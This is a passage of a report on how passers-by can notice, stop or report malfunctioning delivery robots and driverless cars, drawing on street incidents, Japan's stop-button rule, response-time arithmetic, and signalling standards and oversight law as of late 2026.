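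A wheelchair user in the Pittsburgh pilot rated the robots five out of five for safety because they stop when something is in the way and wait until it has moved. She had worked out this rule from watching one robot, and it probably described that robot well. In West Hollywood, however, stopping was part of the problem. A rule that people learn from one company's robot may not hold for another's, or may not protect them when the same robot stops too late.

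Chaney's video had more than 26 million views in less than two weeks, according to The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025). He had shared it to hold Serve accountable and draw attention to the obstacles that disabled people face. The video drew heavy criticism of the company but also hateful attacks on him, which suggests that people who publicly report a robot's mistake may be attacked for doing so.

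In the third case, a group of Coco Robotics' robots blocked a pavement in Chicago on August 31, 2026. Becca Ostien, a runner, filmed them and captioned the video "run route was crowded this morning", as ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports. Coco said a deployment error had rerouted several robots at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company apologised and said that being a good neighbour mattered to it.

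CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reports a broader complaint from residents, who were frustrated by robots causing jams on pavements and in other places that need to be kept clear for pedestrians. Companies answer such complaints by pointing to benefits elsewhere. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, for example, argues in the article republished by GRASP Lab that each robot delivery saves a car trip and so makes the city safer. Even if that is true across Chicago, it is little comfort to someone who can't get past a robot.

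Anyone on the street could see that the robots were blocking the pavement, but not whether this was a fault or how the company's robots normally set off in the morning. Clearer signals of intent would hardly have helped, because the group could still have blocked the way even if every robot had displayed its next move accurately. The company had made a mistake in how it sent the robots out, which a runner had no way to fix from the pavement.

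## How a passer-by can stop or report a robot

A passer-by who notices a robot making a mistake still has to communicate this to the robot or to somebody who controls it. The table lists the ways to do this, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Route | Who can use it | Time it takes | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing in the way | Anyone close enough | Seconds | The robot leaves once the person steps aside |
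| Speech or gesture | Anyone, if the robot responds to strangers | Seconds | The software ignores or misreads it |
| Stop button | Anyone who can reach it, though Japan requires it mainly for the police | Seconds | The person is too far away, or there is no button |
| Call to the remote operator | Depends on the company | Minutes, sometimes close to an hour | Nobody answers |
| Police | Anyone can call them, but only officers can give orders | Minutes or more | Officers may also struggle to reach the operator |
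| Complaint or video | Anyone | Days to months | Nobody has to act on it |

### Standing in the way

Delivery robots and driverless cars are designed to avoid hitting people, so a passer-by can usually stop one by standing in front of it. Sarah Ahern did this after the collision in Jersey City. NJDOT BPRC reports that a bystander stopped the robot, while News 12 reports that it continued afterwards. Both can be true if the robot stopped only while she stood there. She had no evident way to make it wait for the police.

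The robot that collided with a truck in Philadelphia in May 2026 also carried on, driving off after a short pause with a dent in its tyre. In 6abc's *Delivery robot has run-in with driver in Center City Philadelphia* (2026), a witness, Ashley Oteri, recalls that it seemed unfazed and flashed heart-shaped eyes on its screen. Bystanders could not have told from the hearts whether the robot had detected the crash.

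### The cat on 16th Street

Shortly before midnight on October 27, 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped outside Randa's Market in San Francisco to pick up passengers. The shop's cat, KitKat, sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds, according to two witnesses, and then went underneath. Mission Local (2025) describes security footage in which the cat stays near the front right tyre for about 25 seconds. A woman crouches beside the wheel and tries to get the cat away from the car. She backs off a couple of feet, and within seconds the car drives away and runs over the cat.

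The woman noticed the danger, understood it and acted, and she had more time than most passers-by would get. She lacked causal power, one of the conditions for oversight, because she had no way to alert the car to the danger. A taxi driver might also have missed the cat, but would probably have wondered why someone was crouching by the wheel, and the woman could have knocked on the window.

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that driverless cars lack "object permanence" and do not keep track of an animal once it disappears beneath them. If Cummings is right, the car's software had no record of the animal that the woman knew was under the car.

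Her presence may have helped keep the car still, although it was also waiting for its passengers. If so, she freed it to move by stepping back, as most people would for their own safety. To keep a car from moving, a bystander has to stay where it could hurt them.

### Shouting, banging and waving

In January 2023, a driverless Cruise car kept rolling into a fire scene on Hayes Street in San Francisco. A firefighter's report, quoted by Mission Local, describes shouting at the car, banging on its bonnet and finally smashing a window to make it stop. According to headlines collected by the AI Incident Database, this was to keep the car from driving over the hoses. After a windstorm that March, two more Cruise cars drove through warning tape into fallen overhead wires and stopped only when the wires pulled tight.

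Firefighters have uniforms, training and legal authority. If this one had to break a window, a stranger in ordinary clothes would hardly have done better by waving. (Both incidents are more than three years old, and newer cars may respond differently.)

Delivery robots have caused similar trouble. In 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*, Battalion Chief Richard Gorman describes one that entered a fire scene as a crew was lowering a 35-foot ladder. Everyone stopped to watch while it turned back and forth looking for a way out. The firefighters then moved the ladder and a hose, and the robot drove through. The crew had strung caution tape at chest height, but Avride's local manager told the fire department that the robot would have recognised a traffic cone, which is nearer its level.

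So even people with full authority over the scene made room for the robot. Gorman now advises crews to try a "stop gesture" and to immobilise the robot if necessary. Some advanced models respond to hand signals, but only from someone within range of their sensors. A passer-by can't tell which ones do.

Obeying gestures has its own risks. According to a 2022 TechCrunch headline in the AI Incident Database's *レポート 2094*, the robot in the Los Angeles police-tape incident crossed the line "because humans told it to". It is unclear from the headline whether those people were on the street or at a remote workstation.

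A safer design would accept "stop" from anyone and "go" only from the operator. A stranger could then halt a robot in front of police tape but couldn't wave it through. Strangers could still stop robots for fun.

### Japan's stop button

Since April 1, 2023, Japan has required delivery robots to carry a button that stops them. The rule applies to remotely operated vehicles up to 120 centimetres long, 70 centimetres wide and 120 centimetres high (not counting sensors). They must be electric and unable to exceed 6 kilometres per hour, and they must give way to pedestrians. METI's *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, an outline published by Japan's economy ministry, lists these requirements for the emergency stop:

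- It must work by a push button that a person can easily operate from both the front and the rear of the vehicle.
- The button must be easy to identify because it differs strongly in brightness, hue or saturation from the area around it.
- Pressing it must stop the motor immediately.

Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024), a circular for officers, says that if a robot runs at night, people must be able to identify its stop button in the dark. Officers can tell an operator to remove anything that obstructs the button. Before a robot goes into service, its company has to report the button's location and shape. The police also check how the operator finds out that someone has pressed it.

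The circular gives two reasons for the button. Police officers need to be able to stop a robot that is out of control, for example because it has lost its connection. The button also protects people if the remote control switches on by accident while somebody is driving the vehicle directly. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) gives the same reasons. Neither force discusses whether a passer-by who sees a robot about to hit someone may press the button.

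Anyone can reach a brightly coloured stop button that works from both ends of the robot, but a stranger has to guess whether they are allowed to press it. There seem to be no published figures on how often people press these buttons, in an emergency or as a prank. Japan's rule therefore shows that companies can fit such a button to a commercial robot, but not that the button prevents harm.

### A pause switch in a robot restaurant

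Better evidence about stop switches comes from people who work with robots. In *Application and Evaluation of “Anshin Stop Switch” based on Applied Behavior Analysis*, Suita, Nakabo and Anada (2025) tested such a switch in a working robot restaurant (*anshin* roughly means peace of mind). They asked employees in a questionnaire whether the switch helped them avoid hazards and how it might influence their future behaviour, and concluded that it was basically effective.

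*Human and robot coexistence, collaboration, and harmonization* (Suita, 2024) describes a pause switch for robots that cook, make drinks and serve at a restaurant in Haneda, Tokyo. The switch pauses a robot without cutting its power, so the robot keeps its place in its programmed movement and is easy to restart. Staff can wear the switch, so they don't have to walk up to a robot to pause it. Suita evaluated it with all eight members of the team, who rated it highly whatever their job or experience. Two veterans used the pause switch and the ordinary emergency stop in different situations.

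This small study covers people who, unlike bystanders, know the robots, have permission to stop them and are expected to notice trouble as part of their job. A questionnaire also can't show how quickly anyone pressed the switch or whether pressing it prevented an accident. The most useful idea for robots on the street is a pause that is easy to reverse, since people may be more willing to stop a robot if they know it can carry on a moment later.

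When a robot has no obvious off switch, people use force to stop it. In *The robot didn't go rogue*, the columnist Marie Boran discusses a robot that danced for diners at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. It got too close to a table and flung its arms, scattering plates and chopsticks, and the staff had to physically restrain it.

### Three seconds to act

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling at Japan's speed limit of 6 kilometres per hour towards someone 5 metres away who hasn't seen it. It will reach them in 3 seconds. If a passer-by takes 1.5 seconds to notice and judge the situation, then 1.4 seconds to walk 2 metres to the stop button, they will get there with 0.1 seconds left, when the robot is 17 centimetres from the person. Both times are assumptions, and a passer-by who was looking at a phone would probably take longer.

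That isn't enough, because the passer-by still has to press the button, and the robot keeps moving briefly after the motor stops. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about 70 centimetres before it stops. A passer-by behind the robot would have to run to catch it, because the robot moves at 1.7 metres per second and the person in this example walks at 1.4.

Engineers have the same problem in workplaces. Fujitani, Oonishi and colleagues, in *Proposal of a next-generation emergency stop system that “Assist” human*, point out that a person has to approach a mobile robot while it is moving in order to stop it. According to 鈴木, 中村 and colleagues (2015), in *人間共存ロボットの非常停止特性の総合的測定方法に関する検討*, people also have to trade speed against certainty when they operate an emergency stop. They measured people's movements with stereo cameras and related the time taken to the button's position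 and the person's height. A button placed to suit an adult may be awkward for a child or a wheelchair user.

A car at 30 kilometres per hour covers 25 metres in the same 3 seconds and has no button on the outside. After the passer-by has spent 1.5 seconds noticing and judging, the car is still 12.5 metres away. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it could stop in a little over 4 metres. It could therefore stop in time only if it reacts to a wave or a shout almost at once.

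The quickest response is often to shout a warning to the person in danger. This is a good way to prevent an injury but a poor form of oversight, because it can change the consequences of the robot's mistake but doesn't stop the robot from continuing it. The next person in its path may have nobody to warn them.

Earlier warning makes a large difference. In the Japanese hallway study, the robot changed lanes when it was 8 metres away. If the passer-by could tell at that distance that something was wrong, they would have 1.9 seconds to spare after walking to the button. Legible motion could provide this extra time, but only if it gives people reason to think the robot is making a mistake.

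### When stopping a robot is worth it

Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit, for the delay and annoyance, and the harm that a stop would prevent costs 50. If p is the chance of harm, stopping is worthwhile when:

50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. So a passer-by doesn't need to be anywhere near certain.

They do need some evidence, because most robots are working properly. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.5% before the passer-by sees anything unusual, which is odds of 1 to 199. Stopping requires odds of 1 to 50. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio:

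likelihood ratio = P(cue | something is wrong) ÷ P(cue | nothing is wrong)

The ratio must be at least 199 ÷ 50, or about 4, which means the cue must be about four times as likely when something is wrong as when nothing is.

The next table applies this to three cues, with invented probabilities.

| Cue | Probability if something is wrong | Probability if nothing is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm after seeing the cue |
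| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot veers clearly towards a bike lane | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0.5% |
| The robot is 2 metres from the lane and hasn't slowed for a cyclist | 90% | 10% | 9 | 4.3% |
| The robot keeps driving towards police tape | 90% | 2% | 45 | 18% |

The veer shows the robot's goal very clearly but gives the passer-by no reason to stop the robot, because a working robot would veer the same way. The robot's failure to react to the cyclist is useful evidence, but it comes late. At 6 kilometres per hour, the robot reaches the lane 1.2 seconds after the passer-by has enough evidence to justify a stop, and walking to the button takes longer than that.

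The threshold also rises if the attempt may fail. If the passer-by has only a one-in-five chance of stopping the robot in time, the expected benefit is a fifth as large. The chance of harm then has to be above 9%, and the cue has to be about 20 times as likely when something is wrong as when nothing is. An easy restart lowers the threshold. If it makes a needless stop half as bad, a cue that is twice as likely when something is wrong is enough.

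This calculation combines benefits and harms to different people. A stop mainly benefits the cyclist and delays the company and its customer, while the passer-by risks embarrassment or, in front of a car, injury. A passer-by thinking mainly of their own interests would therefore intervene less often than the calculation justifies.

A company might well dislike the result even if everyone followed the calculation. A person who stops a robot whenever the chance of harm is just over 2% will be right about once in 50 stops, and the other 49 could look much like pranks to the company.

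### Pranks, sabotage and doubts about the right to act

Some people interfere with robots for fun or out of hostility. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions people in the city sitting on robots, kicking them and decapitating them. A stop button would at least give pranksters a less destructive way to interfere.

Interference with a car is more serious because there may be someone inside. In San Francisco, two men stood in front of a Waymo, asked the woman in it for her number and kept her from leaving (404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that another passenger was stuck in a Waymo, in grave danger, during an act of vandalism. The first car was right not to drive into the men. But a car can't reliably tell someone protecting a cat from someone trapping a passenger, and a stop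 button on the outside would make it easier to trap passengers.

The case for a public stop button is therefore much stronger for delivery robots, because a needless stop usually just delays a meal. But it still matters where the robot stops. News 12 reports that a train in Florida destroyed a robot that had got stuck on the tracks. A robot that stops on a crossing or a kerb ramp can also block people, so a button that lets someone push the robot aside afterwards would be better than one that locks its wheels.

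Bystanders who doubt their right to act may fail to intervene when they should, which is the opposite problem to misuse. In the Sydney trial, several people left a robot alone when it asked for help, because it wasn't theirs or they felt unqualified. People would presumably hesitate more to stop a robot that seemed to be working properly.

These two problems make each other worse. Because pranksters don't wait for permission as considerate people do, an unexplained button may be pressed more often as a prank than for a good reason. A label saying that anyone may press it in an emergency would help considerate people and make little difference to pranksters. False alarms would be less disruptive if pressing the button also alerted a remote operator, who could look through the cameras and restart the robot within seconds. The company would need enough operators to do this.

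### Calling the operator or the police

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also reports.

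At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo apologised and blamed a surge in requests for remote assistance. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco warned that its own records couldn't show all the effects.

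City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A car that stopped twice would count twice, so fewer cars may have stopped than the 1,500 that NJDOT BPRC gives.

A remote operator is most useful when only one machine has a problem, because operators are hardest to reach when hundreds have the same problem at once. Emergency dispatchers waited that long even with a dedicated number, so an ordinary caller would probably have waited at least as long. There may be a further delay after the caller gets through. Gorman notes that overriding a delivery robot takes time because the human operator first tries to work out how and why it got into trouble.

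The police have more authority than bystanders but may have the same difficulty reaching a robot's operator. Japanese officers can stop or move a delivery robot, or order its operator to change what the robot is doing. If the operator isn't there, the officer telephones them or speaks to them through the robot's equipment. In Shimane, officers who need the phone number must first ask their traffic planning division. Orders to the operator are meant for violations that happen in front of an officer, so a passer-by who sees a robot make a mistake on an ordinary street has to find an officer first.

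Driverless cars don't always respond well to the police. In November 2026, someone filmed a Waymo trying to get round highway patrol cars on a San Francisco freeway (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). The article also describes another Waymo driving through the city with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen.

### Reporting a robot afterwards

A report can't prevent the harm that prompted it, but it doesn't have to arrive within three seconds. It can also affect more robots than a stop button, which halts only one, because a company that learns of a fault can correct the software on its whole fleet.

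In the cat's case, video corrected the public account. Waymo first said, in Mission Local, that the cat had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away. The shop's footage, which became public more than a month later, showed that the cat had been there for about 25 seconds. The shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, said he released it because of conflicting reports. Waymo hadn't replied to a request for the car's own video.

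Waymo said it left the woman out of its account because it didn't want her to feel blamed. That may have been kind, but her attempt to save the cat was the most important fact for anyone asking whether bystanders can oversee these cars. Without the footage and the witnesses, the public would have had only the company's version. KQED (2025) reports that a city supervisor called for robotaxi reform after the cat's death, which is still far from a change in the rules.

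A complaint had a more direct effect at the University of Pittsburgh. A student who uses a wheelchair said that one of Starship Technologies' robots had trapped her at a kerb ramp while it waited to cross the street. The university paused testing and took the robots off campus, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. The university could act quickly because it controlled whether the robots could be there. By contrast, Mark Chaney's video from West Hollywood reached far more people but seems to have led only to promises from Serve.

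Chicago has added a category for delivery robots to 311, the city's number for non-emergency complaints. Those complaints could have some influence because the robot programme there ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, according to the GRASP Lab article. In San Francisco, Waymo made promises at the power-cut hearing that didn't convince the city's supervisors. One supervisor has proposed fines for companies whose cars impede emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026)). Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports that proposed federal standards have a similar aim.

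Reports are also a biased sample of what goes wrong. People report collisions, blocked ramps and dead pets, but a robot that fails to detect a cyclist and misses them by a metre may leave nothing to report. People also can't report errors they don't recognise, as in Holländer and colleagues' experiment. NJDOT BPRC lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps in how cities govern delivery robots, so even a good report may not reach anyone who can compare it with others.

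A passer-by can at least preserve evidence, as Ahern did with her photographs. The Miami Herald reported that Shannon's lawyer, Adam Lederman, told Newsweek he expected Avride's internal records to show that the company needed the public to make its robots safer. Those records might also show whether the robot had detected Shannon before it entered the bike lane, something nobody on Varick Street could have seen.

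## Signalling standards and the law on who oversees a robot

Laws and standards limit what a robot can show bystanders and determine who has to watch it and respond when it goes wrong. In 2026, regulators working on signals have mostly focused on a turquoise exterior lamp that shows when a car is driving itself.

### The turquoise lamp

The law restricts which lights carmakers can fit. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 limits the colours, positions, brightness and activation patterns of exterior lamps, and Canada has a similar rule, as Tran and colleagues note. UN Regulation No. 149 allows cars to project only white symbols onto the road, which would rule out the green crossing in Luo and colleagues' experiment. These rules bind the makers of driverless cars, even though regulators didn't write them with such cars in mind.

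In 2019, the engineering association SAE International published J3134, a voluntary recommended practice for marker lamps that show when an automated driving system is on. Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself* (2024) describes J3134 as guidance for developing a standard that didn't yet exist. The main argument for turquoise lamps, given in Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025), is that people can easily tell them apart from other vehicle lamps and traffic lights (although they can confuse some shades with green).

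In December 2023, California and Nevada gave Mercedes permits to use turquoise lamps with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road the whole time. California's permit covered test cars for an initial two years, while Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year until the state changes its law (Roberts, 2023, *Turquoise lights = AV for Mercedes in US*).

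In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot, the system that the lamps were meant to signal. WardsAuto reports that the 2026 S-Class gets an advanced Level 2 system in the US instead. The Nevada permit therefore has little to apply to. In Germany, Mercedes has an exemption for test cars until July 2028.

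On October 23, 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed allowing cyan marker lamps nationally (EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren't Expected to Monitor* (2026)). According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, a car could have four to eight lamps, at least 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground. They would shine steadily, and only while nobody in the car has to monitor the road. Carmakers wouldn't have to fit the lamps, so a pedestrian couldn't conclude from a missing lamp that a person was driving.

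### A lamp that meant the wrong thing

Carmakers in China adopted a signal before anyone had fixed its meaning. Li Auto introduced turquoise lamps in 2022, and most Chinese brands followed, according to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026). The mandatory lighting standard, GB 4785, permitted only white, yellow, amber and red, but regulators didn't enforce this until July 27, 2026, when they stopped certifying new passenger cars with the lamps (Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026)).

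Many of these lamps were on Level 2 cars, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road. More than 70% of the new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have Level 2 systems, while the first Level 3 models have only begun demonstrations in certain areas, according to 央广网's *“小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026). Suppose 1,000 cars with lit lamps pass a pedestrian, and 10 of them are driving at Level 3. If the pedestrian takes each lamp to mean that nobody in the car has to watch the road, they will be right 1% of the time.

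A draft revision of GB 4785, published on October 20, would standardize what the lamps mean. Cars below Level 3 couldn't have them. On other cars they would be optional, and they would switch on and off with the automated system, not by hand. The draft also sets rules for text displays and human-like patterns, according to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026). Comments are open until December 19, 2026, and the revision is due to take effect on January 1, 2028. Regulators still have to decide what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars that already have the lamps.

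A UN working group is also drafting a regulation on marker lamps, and the drafts have become less strict. A June 2026 draft from GTB, an international group of lighting experts, made front and rear lamps compulsory (GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026)). The working group then asked governments basic questions, such as whether the lamps should work on parked cars (GlobalAutoRegs' *AV signalling* (2026)). By September, GTB had a draft that applies only to vehicles whose makers choose to fit the lamps and includes a tentative statement that countries may still prohibit them.

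If all three drafts took effect as they stand, a lit lamp would mean roughly the same thing in each place, but bystanders anywhere could infer very little from an unlit or missing one. Singapore's rules for trials of driverless vehicles already let officials require a distinctive light. It was the only country where Tran and colleagues found an enacted law specifically about such vehicles' signals.

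The UN also has rules for automated driving itself, in Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. In November 2026, the United States, China, the EU and four other governments asked for authority to begin amending them (Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*). A UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, while a global technical regulation takes effect through each country's own law. These rules mainly concern how the driving system performs, so they could make errors rarer but do little to help a bystander notice one.

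### Why regulators prefer status signals

All of these lamps are status signals. No regulator has proposed requiring a light that means "I will yield", though researchers have tested that message far more often than status signals.

One likely reason is that a status signal is easy to inspect. An inspector can check that the lamp shows whether the automated system is on or off. To check an intent signal, an inspector would need to know what the car did next and whom the signal was for. A car that truthfully signals it is yielding can still mislead someone else at the kerb, as the experiment with cars joining a queue showed.

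Mercedes points out that status lamps also help the police see whether a driver is allowed to do something else at the wheel. The September proposal to the UN group lists three reasons for the lamps: social acceptance, traffic enforcement and letting emergency vehicles through (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026)). It does not list helping pedestrians judge whether to cross.

Regulators may also be wary because researchers still disagree about intent signals, and because brake lights and indicators already show some of what a car will do. Tran and colleagues advise regulators to standardise basics such as colour, brightness and when a lamp comes on, while allowing designs to differ in other ways. That seems right for now, because a regulator that required a yielding light today would be choosing among designs tested mostly in virtual reality, on cars that were working properly.

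In March 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published voluntary guidance on how automated vehicles should signal their intent, *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (ISO/PAS 23735). It covers how signals should fit with the car's motion, whether people can learn them, and whether they reach the right person. Toyota, whose research contributed to the guidance, emphasises that a car's movement can itself communicate, which might make some extra hardware unnecessary.

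ISO's stated aims include reducing public confusion and increasing "public acceptance and trust". A better aim would be trust that matches how reliable a car is, since a signal can raise trust in faulty cars as well as working ones.

For oversight, a status lamp is useful mainly at the start, when it can help a pedestrian notice that a car is driving itself and realise that waving at the person in the driver's seat may not work. But the lamp doesn't show whether the car has detected them, and it might make them slightly less careful. In Lau and colleagues' online experiment, people were slightly more willing to cross when a vehicle had a steady status light, whether or not it was braking.

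### Should driverless cars have labels?

The technical drafts come amid a dispute over whether people should be able to tell that a car is driving itself. Jack Stilgoe of University College London and colleagues asked about 4,800 people in Britain whether they agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself. The survey found that 87% agreed and 4% disagreed. Among a smaller group of experts asked the same question, 44% agreed and 28% disagreed.

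The case for labels rests largely on a right to know. People on the street haven't agreed to take part in a company's trial, and they can't hold anyone to account for a machine they don't recognise. A label might also help them interpret odd behaviour. Someone who sees an ordinary-looking car hesitate at an empty crossing may assume the driver is letting them cross.

Opponents worry that people will exploit labelled cars. A pedestrian who knows that a car will always stop has less reason to wait for a gap, and a driver has less reason to avoid cutting in. In 2016, Volvo planned to leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked for this reason. Other people might trust a labelled car too much. Labels could also shift the burden of avoiding accidents onto other road users, who would have to learn how to behave around the cars.

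There is little evidence that people exploit labelled cars. The China Automotive Standardization Research Institute warned in July 2026 that the blue lamps encouraged other drivers to cut in or follow too closely, but the press accounts include no figures. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), Fuest, Feierle and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator with automated cars that strictly followed German traffic rules. They compared marked and unmarked cars at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change. Marking the cars did not change how people drove or how they rated the automated cars.

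This is somewhat reassuring, but the participants were meeting these cars for the first time, and people need some experience of how a car reacts before they can exploit it. The researchers expected that people might adapt after repeated encounters. A city where people meet such cars every day would be a better place to look for exploitation.

The dispute over labels no longer matters for many robots, because people can already see what they are. The ISO guidance on visual signals covers cars that a person can't drive, and it assumes they will look distinctive enough to make this "readily apparent". The men who trapped a passenger in a Waymo in San Francisco could recognise the car without a turquoise lamp, so removing labels wouldn't protect such a car from them.

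Whether to label automated vehicles matters most for private cars that switch between a human driver and an automated one, since they may look identical in both modes. Here the right to know seems the stronger argument, because the confusion over who is watching the road is real and the harm from labelling is so far mostly conjecture. But the Chinese experience suggests that a label is worth having only if it is strictly defined.

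### Robots on the pavement

*Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (ISO/TR 4448-1, 2024) describes bystanders better than most of the research literature does. It calls people on the pavement "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained" in relation to the machine's task, and says that machines have never before moved among such people without an attendant nearby.

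It is a technical report, so it provides information but imposes no duties. The planned series it belongs to goes further, with parts on how robots should behave on footways, what should happen after a crash, and a recorder for data from each journey. Such a recorder could help settle cases like Conor Shannon's, where the main question is what the robot had detected.

Part 8 is meant to cover signals from robots to people. ISO abandoned the first proposal, on "social communication" by devices on footways, on April 28, 2024 (*Intelligent transport systems — Public-area Mobile Robots (PMR) — Part 8* (2024)). Four days later it registered a new proposal with a narrower title about communication signals. ISO seems not to have published a standard yet. A company designing a delivery robot in late 2026 can therefore give it blinking eyes, hearts or a siren without breaking any international rule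 on what these mean.

State laws in the US are more concrete. Washington State's 2019 law on delivery robots, a typical example, requires a robot to display a unique number and the company's name and contact details, and to have front and rear lights if it runs after dark. The lights help people notice the robot, as do the flags that many companies add. The contact details let a passer-by who notices a problem report it.

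A rule requiring a name and phone number on the robot's side may do more for oversight than any other rule on signals, and it is also the cheapest to meet. But it only works if a passer-by can get close enough to read the number and somebody answers the call. Even emergency dispatchers had trouble getting an answer during the San Francisco power cut.

### Homes, hospitals and humanoids

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is unusual in treating the general public and bystanders as a separate group. The other groups are users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, the standard defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, which a designer can use to specify a system or assess an existing one.

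This structure is sensible because a robot can be transparent to one group but not to another. A detailed log helps an investigator but is useless to someone on the pavement. The standard's higher levels for users include explanations on request of what the system has just done, but a cyclist with a robot two metres ahead has no time to ask for one.

Safety standards for service robots focus on hazards. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. It addresses matters like collisions and stopping, and a manufacturer can meet it without giving bystanders any way to understand the robot.

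A delivery robot stops where it is when its power is cut, but a two-legged humanoid robot may fall on whoever pressed the button. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. If such robots reach the street, a public stop button would have to make them sit or crouch before cutting the power, which takes time a bystander may not have.

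### Who the law puts in charge

Lawmakers who define oversight have consistently given it to people with a formal connection to the machine.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest rules on who oversees a system. An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The system's provider must design it so that those people can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, and override or stop it. These requirements are close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. A passer-by has not been assigned to oversee the robot and has no training or authority to do so.

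Whether the Act covers a street robot depends on the type of machine. Driverless cars fall under EU vehicle-approval law, so the Act's oversight duties don't apply to them directly, although the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A delivery robot would normally count as machinery. Under the text adopted in 2024, its AI would be high-risk if it served a safety function and EU law required an outside body to assess it. Many robots might not meet both conditions. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, may also have changed how the Act applies to machinery.

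The high-risk duties aren't in effect yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so it would apply to a robot.

Other laws make a similar distinction. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a "user-in-charge" as someone inside the vehicle and in a position to control it, and makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys without one. Washington State's law requires an employee or agent of the company to control or monitor each delivery robot. It specifies that the customer who ordered the delivery is not the operator, so a bystander clearly isn't either.

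California comes closest to giving bystanders a way to talk to whoever oversees a driverless car. Under a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, driverless cars there have since July 2026 needed a two-way voice link so that emergency officials near the car can talk to a remote operator. A similar link could have helped the woman who crouched by the Waymo in San Francisco. But lawmakers wrote the requirement for officials, and the company decides whether its operators act on what a bystander tells them.

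There is good reason to leave bystanders out of these definitions. If the law counted them as overseers, a company could use their presence to justify employing fewer people to watch its robots. It could also try to blame a witness who failed to act. Lawmakers could still give bystanders a right to stop or report a robot without a duty to do so, as they do with fire alarms.

### What the standards test

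The table sets out what each instrument does for a bystander.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Binding? | Step it mainly serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Canadian and UN lighting rules | In force | Yes | None; they limit which signals people can see |
| SAE J3134 | Published in 2019 | No | Noticing |
| US marker-lamp rule | Proposed | Would bind carmakers that fit the lamps | Noticing |
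| China's GB 4785 revision | Draft, planned for January 2028 | Would bind carmakers | Noticing |
| UN marker-lamp regulation | Working draft | Would bind countries that apply it | Noticing |
| UN automated-driving rules | Existing, with amendments proposed | Through the countries that apply them | None directly |
| ISO/PAS 23735 | Published in 2025 | No | Inferring |
| ISO/TR 4448-1 | Published in 2024 | No | None directly |
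| ISO 4448, part 8 | Proposal registered in 2024 | No | Inferring, if ISO completes it |
| Washington State's robot law | In force | Yes | Noticing and reporting |
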